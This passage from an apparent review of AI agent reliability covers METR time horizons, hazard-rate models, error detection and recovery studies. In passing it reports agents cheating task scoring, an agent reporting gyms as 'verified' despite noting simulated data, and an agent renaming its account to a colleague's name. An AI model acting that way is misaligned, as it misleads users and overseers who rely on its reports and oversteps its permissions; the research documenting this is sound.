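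The example is unrepresentative, because eight of the ten models did better on the third group than this baseline predicts. The baseline's predictions are also too high for a constant failure rate per minute. A task of 30 minutes or more is at least six times as long as one of five minutes or less, so the prediction for Qwen3 30B should be at most 0.758⁶, or 19%. With that correction, all ten models did better than a constant rate predicts, although Qwen3 30B did so only narrowly. The gap is much larger for the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 solved 93% of the shortest tasks, so a constant rate predicts that it would solve at most 17% of tasks of two hours or more, but it solved 80% of them.

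The paper's data suggest that the failure rate per minute falls with task length, most clearly in the last group, where success didn't fall at all. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

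### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how agents' success varies with human task time come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. Staff also check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, since these can change the result.

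The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, based on how long the task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) listed time horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence for an upper limit. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

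In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

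The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

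### Ord's half-life

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so users also need to know how far the horizon shrinks when they ask for more. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope,

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

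where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate s is

T_s = T₅₀ × ln s / ln 0.5

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the formula turns a 50% horizon of 59 minutes into an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15.

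This is the p^N formula with human minutes in place of steps. Under that formula, raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the 50% horizon, and raising it to 0.9975 doubles the horizon again. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how horizons can grow exponentially while the gains in step accuracy shrink.

You can't tell from a good exponential fit how often an agent recovers from its mistakes. If an agent repairs a fixed share of its errors, its probability of surviving N steps is (1 − h)^N, where h is the chance of an unrepaired error at each step. Repair lowers h and lengthens the half-life, but the curve stays exponential. Ord thought a constant hazard would suggest that tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the second conclusion doesn't follow.

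Ord called the evidence only suggestive. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, better for some models and worse for others. It fitted human results poorly. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so the curve would predict 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

### The Weibull fit

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

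S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale parameter λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with t. When k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Most values were close to 0.6, at which the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. For people, k was about 0.37, at which the hazard drops by about a third. Ord changed his mind because the result was statistically significant for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it. Better models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every task length, while k hardly changed.

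The table shows what different values of k imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours | 308 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k, whose hazard falls faster, is more likely to complete a task of several days but fails more often on tasks of a few minutes.

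The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that a worker who completes half of all 12-hour tasks reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of half a second or less. The Weibull curve can fit the middle of the data well and still be badly wrong at the extremes.

METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ widely at high success rates. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Measuring a 99% horizon would be hard because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and any broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time.

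### How the hazard can rise within a run and fall across tasks

In the Weibull curve fitted to METR's data, t is the total length of a task, not the time elapsed within a run. METR compares an agent's success on one-hour tasks with its success on different tasks that take four hours, and the fitted hazard describes how success changes between the two sets. This would equal the hazard at a given point in a run only if a four-hour task were a one-hour task with three more hours of similar work attached. METR's data therefore can't show that an agent becomes safer as it works, which is what Ord's title suggests.

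Long tasks may also be easier per minute than short ones. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reported that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. The more natural interpretation is that human minutes are a poor measure of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Reading the results as a survival curve would instead imply that agents almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30 of a task.

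Some risks don't grow with task length. An agent can misread the instructions for a five-minute task as easily as those for a five-hour one. If it misreads them 5% of the time, these errors will look like a high failure rate per minute on short tasks and a negligible one on long tasks.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks is probably the most important reason. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that if some tasks have a higher hazard than others, the average survival curve will fall more slowly than an exponential, even when the hazard is constant within every task. He suggested the same explanation for the human curve, which combines people of different ability. The low k for people therefore doesn't prove that they are better at correcting their mistakes.

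Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at how the model did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had given the agent a 50% chance of success, six attempts at each would have produced all successes or all failures on only about 3% of them.

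Such a mixture can hide even a hazard that rises in every run. An example is the chain of clean, contaminated and failed states from the previous section, with no repair and a 20% chance per step that a contaminated run fails. Half the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. The hazard again starts at zero and rises within each kind of task.

| Task length | Easy tasks survived | Hard tasks survived | All tasks survived | Failure rate per added step, all tasks |
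|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 99% | 76% | 88% | 1.3% |
| 20 steps | 99% | 47% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 40 steps | 97% | 17% | 57% | 1.2% |
| 80 steps | 93% | 2% | 47% | 0.4% |
| 160 steps | 86% | under 0.1% | 43% | 0.1% |

The combined failure rate rises briefly and then falls to less than a tenth of its peak, although it never falls for either kind of task alone. The combined rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks. Easy tasks make up 57% of the surviving runs after 10 steps and 98% after 80. The decline therefore doesn't mean that individual runs become safer as they continue.

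The figures for accuracy early and late in a run don't have this selection effect, because *How Fast Do Agents Rot* kept scoring runs after they had gone wrong, and those runs pulled the average down. A hazard rate leaves out every run that has already failed. Average step accuracy can therefore fall during a batch of runs while the hazard among the surviving runs also falls.

The failure rate could still fall during a run. An agent that has explored a codebase and passed its first tests may well be less likely to fail than one that has just started. To detect this, researchers would have to repeat the same task many times and record when each run first went wrong, so that differences between tasks and earlier errors could not distort the rate.

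Which failure rate to use depends on the decision. A company about to give an agent a varied set of new tasks can use the curve fitted across tasks, since it doesn't know which will be hard. If it plans to run the same task every day, that curve is a poor guide. GPT-5's results suggest that a task near the horizon is often one the agent almost always or almost never completes, and a few trial runs will usually show which. If a check has just found an error in a run, neither the average across tasks nor p applies. In TRAVERSE's software runs, the next step then had about a 40% chance of being wrong.

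## Error detection

The survival formulas contain a single detection rate, d, but researchers use the word "detection" for four different abilities. The first is recognizing that a run has failed. The final tests did this in the website run, which was enough to reject the result. The second is locating the error, because anyone fixing the agent would also need to know that it went wrong at step 2. The third is noticing the error in time to save the run. The agent itself had to notice the wrong folder before the run ended, and preferably before it had written many pages there. The fourth is distinguishing errors from correct steps. A check that warned about the folder in every run would have caught this error but still been useless, because it would also have interrupted all the runs in which the folder was right.

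In the formulas, d is the chance of noticing an error in time to save the run. Many published figures instead measure whether someone can tell afterwards that a run failed, or where it failed, which helps with debugging. An error can come to light through the agent's own reasoning, an error signal from the environment, or a person or another model reading the run.

### What agents notice on their own

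Rahman and colleagues had AI models read the reasoning that followed an agent's first mistake and record whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong. The agent never did in 38.5% of runs, and it caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. In a little under half, it noticed after feedback from the environment showed that something was wrong.

These agents eventually noticed 61.5% of first mistakes, but that figure doesn't determine d, the chance of noticing a mistake at a single opportunity. If 20 steps remain after a mistake, a constant 4.7% chance of noticing it at each step would produce the same 61.5%, and so would noticing 61.5% of mistakes immediately and the rest never.

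Rahman and colleagues call their self-detection results directional because the samples were small. They also regard 38.5% as a lower limit on how often agents miss their mistakes, since the method needs visible reasoning. The figure could just as well be too high, because an agent that notices a mistake without mentioning it is counted as missing it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of models from the R1 family as they solved school mathematics problems. The models reached the right answer but left the error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

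*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar gap. A Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors when asked but corrected 29.1%, while GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% and corrected 26.8%. In the one-chance model, the share of errors corrected is dr, which can't exceed d. The Claude model must therefore have corrected errors it hadn't reported, perhaps by solving the problem again, so the share of errors a model reports is only a rough estimate of d.

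In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. Rahman and colleagues call these runs silent failures. Someone who checks only the last step will miss about five failures in six. This high share is partly explained by the fact that most steps are correct even in runs that fail. The last step was wrong in 15.9% of failed runs, which is higher than the average error rates implied by the same data (4.8% for software and 11.2% for computer use).

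### Can models find an error when they look for one?

Agents might miss their mistakes because language models can't find errors in their own work even when they try. This was largely true in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied models that reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and reviewing sometimes made their results worse.

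Reviewing its own answers can make a model less accurate if it raises false alarms. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right, detects half of its wrong answers and fixes half of those. That adds 5 percentage points. If it also flags 10% of its right answers as wrong and replaces each with a wrong one, it loses 8 points, and its score falls from 80% to 77%. This risk is greater for a model that starts out more accurate, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

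In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. They noted that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the known right answer to tell the model when to stop revising. Their data set has 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or keeping track of objects as people swap them, with the first mistake marked in each. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where it was. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time, so detection (d) was low. Recovery (r) was much better. Once the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could correct wrong answers while doing little damage to right ones.

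Tyen and colleagues asked models to check a whole solution at once, then each step, then each step with written reasoning. As the number of checks increased, the models did considerably worse on solutions without mistakes. The researchers suggest that every check carries some chance of a false alarm, so more checks produce more false alarms. A checker with a 2% false-alarm rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in 43% of error-free 28-step runs.

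Newer models are much better at these puzzles. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested reasoning models on them in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* OpenAI's o3 found the first mistake in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4.

The researchers also interrupted smaller reasoning models partway through a correct solution, inserted a wrong step or a made-up fact, and let the models continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, although the researchers had chosen only problems that every model could solve. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" often came before a recovery. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning in a style without such phrases, the models did worse.

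Current models can often find an error in a text that contains everything needed to check it. But when an agent is working in the wrong folder, its reasoning may be perfectly consistent, and it can discover the error only by looking at the environment, which nobody has asked it to do.

### Errors with and without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents react when a tool goes wrong in the middle of a task. The 24 tasks included booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In each faulty trial, one tool call failed once. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and a rejected parameter name. In the fourth, the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. An AI judge that was not told whether there was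 a fault read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Result of the tool call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Rejected parameter name | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The agents noticed the three faults with error messages equally often, 91.3% of the time overall, even though these faults call for quite different responses. The error message seems to matter more for detection than the kind of fault.

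The last row changes the meaning of the others. If agents report a problem 26.8% of the time whatever happens, some of their detections are luck. Subtracting that luck leaves a true detection rate of about 44% for wrong values and 88% for faults with an error message. (If x is the true rate, then x + (1 − x) × 0.268 = 0.588.)

Correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an agent makes errors at 3% of steps, the rate Rahman and colleagues found after a correct step in software runs, and all its errors are quiet. In 1,000 steps it would report a problem after 18 of the 30 wrong steps and 260 of the 970 correct ones, so only 6% of its reports would concern a real error. The true share is probably higher, since some of the reports in Kraishan's fault-free trials may have been comments on other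 obstacles in the task. Even so, false alarms are too common for a harness to simply stop the run whenever an agent sounds doubtful.

Longer reasoning didn't make models report more errors. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with more direct models from the same families. The reasoning models reported problems less often (by 9.3 percentage points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points). They may have noticed some faults without saying so, which the judge would have missed. The difference in reporting was clear only for the Qwen pair, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. In a further test with one pair, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. This barely changed detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

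*AgentCheck* (2026) also found this pattern when it tested five agent configurations with twelve kinds of fault, scoring each kind out of ten. Average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 for faults in running a tool, and from 4.2 to 5.2 for bad data. These are pass rates rather than detection rates. They also varied between models, with DeepSeek averaging about 7 on bad data.

A harness can turn an explicit error into a silent one. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent, which ended that agent's work. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced, so anyone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect a crash.

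### Evidence that agents don't use

An agent often has the evidence it needs to find its mistake, even without an error message. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a collection in which teams of agents answer research questions, and seven came from a collection that also includes programming tasks. The annotator, a Claude model, read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and whether any agent responded.

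The study has no figures for the model's agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, the researchers compared the model's answers with existing human labels for the step that decided each of the 88 Who&When runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, and in 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. Some disagreement is expected because an error can begin before the step that decides the outcome. The model placed the start of the error later than the human label in only 11 runs.

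In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those runs (about 10%). In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

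The sample contains only failures, so it overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. An annotator that knows a run failed may also see a contradiction that was hard to spot during the run.

Something flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The warning came from the agent that made the error or the agent directing it in 17 of these runs, from a tool or checker in nine, and from another agent in three. In 14 other runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by asking for verification, and nobody acted on it.

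A controlled test found the same neglect in newer models. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false facts in simulated customer-service tasks and tested five configurations, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One false fact put the return date of an airline booking before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, so the agents could have noticed the contradiction without further information. In all 149 runs, the agent relied on the false date.

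### What a second reader can find

A second reader is not biased toward a plan of its own and can focus on checking the whole run. To measure how much this helps, Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to read complete TRAVERSE runs and identify the first mistake, if any. In each cell below, the first figure is for software runs and the second is for computer use. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of failed and correct runs.

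| Judge | First mistake located | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% / 29.9% | 71% / 97% | 48% / 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% / 32.2% | 62% / 93% | 34% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% / 24.6% | 32% / 92% | 17% / 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% / 32.3% | 82% / 98% | 55% / 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% / 27.7% | 66% / 92% | 39% / 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.1% / 22.7% | 74% / 84% | 54% / 62% |

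The best judge for software identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed runs, and the best for computer use did so in 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half the runs in both domains, which may be close enough to help a person who is debugging. Matching the exact step is a strict standard, since the human annotators didn't always agree on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest on software partly because it rarely reported a mistake. It flagged 97 of the 306 failed runs and found the right step in 22 of those 97 (23%). GPT-5.5 found the right step in 27% of the failed runs it flagged, so the two models differ more in how often they report a mistake than in how well they locate it.

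Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at detecting whether a run failed than at identifying where. They base this on F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best F1 for detecting failed runs was 70% for software and 88% for computer use. But 75% of the computer-use runs in TRAVERSE had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. For software, where 51% had failed, it would score 68%, which only GPT-5.5 beat. By this measure, the judges' verdicts on whole runs are barely better than flagging every run. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failed computer-use runs, but also about 79% of the correct ones.

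Unlike a live monitor, these judges could also see how each run ended. A mistake at step 2 is easier to recognize after an error message at step 23, so their results probably overstate how often the same models would notice an error in time.

Error detection does not require a general-purpose model. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs located mistakes better than much larger ones. *Error Trace Regression* uses a statistical method that compares each step with a set of healthy runs and estimates from the unusual steps where a run went wrong. On three benchmarks, it identified the step that caused the failure with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own output. Sensitivity does not account for false alarms. The method also needs healthy runs for comparison, which a company is more likely to have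 for routine work than for a new task.

### The cost of noticing late

In another fault that He and colleagues planted, an airline agent tries to change a booking, and the tool reports success although the booking hasn't changed. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking, but it can avoid a false statement only if it does so before telling the customer that the flight has changed. Based on the published figures, the 141 runs in the main analysis break down as follows.

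| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 had dropped the false claim by the end. A study that measured only whether agents eventually noticed the error would count those 26 as successful detections, even though all of them had already acted on the false report.

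Whether an agent checked the booking in time depended heavily on the model. The Luna version of GPT-5.6 did so in all 29 of its runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of its 30. It also depended on the interface. Removing a cue to read the booking again reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 to 0 out of 115, and raised the number that relied on the false report from 76 to 115. A detection rate measured in one harness may therefore be far from the rate in another, even for the same model.

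The three-state chain (clean, contaminated, failed) can put a price on delay when there is no single deadline. Take its earlier values: an error rate q of 0.03, a chance b of 0.05 per step that a contaminated run fails, and a repair chance u of 0.25 per step. Now suppose nobody can notice an error for the first k steps. The run has to survive those steps before repair can begin, so the share of errors repaired before they cause a failure falls from u/(u + b) to

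(1 − b)^k × u/(u + b)

If F is the share of errors that end in failure (1 minus this expression), the run lasts 1/(qF) + 1/b steps on average.

| Delay before anyone can notice | Errors repaired before failure | Average steps to failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 220 |
| 5 steps | 64% | 114 |
| 10 steps | 50% | 87 |
| 20 steps | 30% | 68 |
| Never noticed | 0% | 53 |

A five-step delay in detecting errors almost halves the average length of a run before it fails. It lowers the share of errors repaired by as much as cutting the chance of repair per step from 25% to 9% would. After 20 steps, most errors have already caused a failure, so even perfect repair at that point would stop only 36% of errors from causing one.

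Delays of this size are realistic. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the start of the error and the failure was 5.5 steps, so in half of the runs a check that took six or more steps to notice the error would have been too late. The mean gap was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126, so a much slower check would still have been in time in some runs.

The chain assigns the same risk to every step, but in the airline task the risk is concentrated in the message to the customer. Checking the booking once, just before that message, would help as much as checking it after every step. Checking it just after the message would be too late to prevent the false statement.

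## Recovery after an error

When git reported an error at step 23, the website agent still had its finished pages and could have moved them into the repository. Researchers would disagree about whether moving them counts as recovery, because they use the word for three different outcomes.

### Three meanings of recovery

In the weakest sense, an agent recovers when it returns to correct steps. The website agent would meet this definition once it wrote a page in the right folder, even if it left the earlier pages in the wrong one. *Sentry* (2026), which describes a system that steps in when an agent goes wrong, uses a similar test. An AI judge counts a failure as resolved if the agent stops the faulty behaviour and makes progress based on what it observes, but not if the repair relies on unsupported assumptions.

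Other researchers check whether the agent undid the error's effects. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) counts an error as corrected if its effect is gone at the end of the run. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to return the computer to its state before the error.

The remaining definition equates recovery with final success. Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it solves the task after a first mistake, whatever happened in between. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) also judge recovery by whether the agent completes the task.

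After making an error, an agent can finish the task or remove the error without doing both. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, Dokme and colleagues recorded 84 runs that completed the task after an error. The error remained in 40 of them, and some of these runs left a duplicate payment. In customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors when it had repair instructions, but it never went on to achieve the user's goal.

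In the survival formulas, an error counts as repaired once it can no longer make the run miss its goal or break a constraint. An agent can therefore leave behind a stray copy of a web page but must undo a duplicate payment. The recovery rate, r, is the share of detected errors that are repaired. The final success rate overstates repair when tests miss leftover damage, and understates it when an agent fixes its first mistake but fails because of another.

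| Study | Errors studied | What counts as recovery | Rate without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene* | All errors found in a set of runs | The error is resolved later in the run | 54.8% (desktop), 32.8% (web) |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistakes | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Errors from failed runs | The agent completes the task in at least one of three attempts | At most 25.5% |
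| Dokme and colleagues | Selected errors with a lasting effect | The error is gone, the task is done and nothing else is damaged; in tasks with a live user, the agent has also told the user | At most 16% |

The choice of errors matters as much as the definition of recovery. *When to Intervene* includes errors that an agent fixes at the next step. Hu and colleagues use only errors that an agent failed to undo in a run that later failed, so they leave out errors that are easier to fix.

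### What each response repairs

An agent that notices an error can respond in several ways, each repairing something different. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

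| Response | What it can repair | Effect in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the action | A temporary fault or a badly formed command | The wrong colleague gets the message again |
| Replan | The choice of next actions | The agent may find Alex, but the account keeps its new name |
| Undo | A change that the agent can reverse | The account gets its old name back |
| Compensate | Some of the harm from an action that it can't reverse | The agent explains the misdirected message to the colleague who got it |
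| Ask a person | Missing information or permission | Someone tells the agent how to reach Alex |
| Stop safely | Nothing, but it prevents further damage and waste | The 81 turns of waiting end |

Recovery in this run required several of them, because a new plan alone would have left the account renamed, and restoring the name would not have helped the agent find the repository.

Retrying works best when the environment reveals what went wrong. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of the malformed tool calls that hardware faults caused. They either noticed that the intended change hadn't happened or compared their call with the format the tool required. They never recovered when a fault made the model repeat one token up to its output limit, because the test harness treated this as a lack of progress and ended the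 run before the model could try to recover.

Replanning can fail because the new plan keeps the false belief that caused the error. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. Four of those responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. In the Alex Turner run, a plan to send a reminder would have changed the agent's next action, but the agent would still have believed that Alex had received the question. To replan usefully, an agent has to identify the belief that caused the error and check it before choosing what to do next.

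Compensation is often proposed, but there is little evidence of it in practice. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) graded the public evidence for eight recovery mechanisms in 50 agent harnesses, runtimes and research systems, and found no harness in which compensation had been shown to work. Only 19 of 128 reports from real use described a full recovery, though this share can't be treated as a recovery rate because users are probably more likely to write about recoveries that went wrong.

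### Software agents and computer-use agents

Rahman and colleagues report an average recovery rate of 30.5%, but the rate varied widely between kinds of work. Software agents did not identify the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents, which worked in a terminal, usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. The average is closer to 19% because the study had about three times as many computer-use runs as software runs.

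If d counts only the mistakes that the agent notices in its reasoning, the one-chance model can't account for the software result, because d would be 24% and dr can't exceed d. At least 48% of the software runs with a mistake must therefore have succeeded without the agent noticing the mistake in its reasoning.

Rahman and colleagues attribute these successes to feedback from the environment. A failing test exposes the error, and a passing test confirms the fix. An agent can keep editing code until the test passes without writing that it made a mistake. So d must be the probability that either the agent or its environment exposes the error in a way that changes what the agent does. An estimate based only on the agent's written reasoning would be far too low for software work.

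Computer-use agents, by contrast, detect errors often enough but have less feedback to show whether a repair worked, so r is low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two sets of runs also differ in their tasks and models. An agent will fail at a task beyond its ability even if it notices every mistake. Later work may also have overwritten some of the software mistakes without any deliberate repair.

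A cleaner test keeps the task and the model the same and changes only the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) did this with ten pairs of runs and recorded how the agents responded to each sign of failure. The most common response, diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix, resolved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. Changing strategy was less common but worked in all 16 cases. The runs differed mainly in whether the harness turned a failure into feedback the agent could use.

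The PI harness had no default time limit on commands. In 34 of its runs across two benchmarks, the final command never returned, so the agent got no further information. In one such run, the model Kimi K3 waited until the 40-minute deadline and produced no output file. On the same task in another harness, the command also hung, but a time limit ended it and the model recovered. Rahman and colleagues concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than on the harness. The Kimi K3 case suggests feedback and the harness are hard to separate, because the harness controls how much feedback reaches the agent.

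In the failing runs in both harnesses, the agent tended to dismiss or skip the decisive warning when it came from a test the agent had written itself.

### Taking over after an error

Hu and colleagues measured recovery by restarting agents partway through their own failed runs. They ran six agents on long desktop workflows, collected 619 failed runs and located the root cause of each. They then rebuilt the computer's state at several points up to 25 steps after the root cause, which gave 2,250 starting states. The same agent resumed from each state with the original history and no warning, and had up to 100 more steps to finish.

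The ranges below cover the six takeover points. The last column shows how often each agent completed ordinary tasks from a fresh start. In both cases, a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Recognized a problem | Completed the task after taking over | Completed tasks from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16–32% | 19–26% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 0–8% | 69% |
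| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 7–23% | 67% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 22–33% | 2–6% | 18% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to recognize a problem but recovered less often than GPT 5.5 and Kimi-K3. Overall, the six agents succeeded in 15.6% of runs in which they recognized the error, compared with 12.2% of other runs. Noticing an error therefore made little difference to the outcome, and agents often left the affected data unchanged after noticing one.

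The last two columns of the table aren't directly comparable. The ordinary tasks are shorter, since a typical workflow joins three of them, and the takeover states come only from workflows the agent had already failed. Each agent also had to recover from its own failures, so the recovery rates don't rank the agents fairly either.

The effects of an error can become easier to see as its cause becomes harder to find. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot of the error dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. Between those two points, GPT 5.5's rate of recognizing a problem rose from 16% to 21%, but its completion rate fell from 26% to 19%. Fewer runs lasted until the later point, so part of the change may come from a different mix of cases.

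Training can improve recovery, though not by much so far. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on about 8,600 runs in which an agent had repaired an earlier error. The model then recognized 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised the rate to 23.6%. When the model trained on repairs took over immediately after an error, it completed 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%, but it still completed none when it started 20 or more steps after the error.

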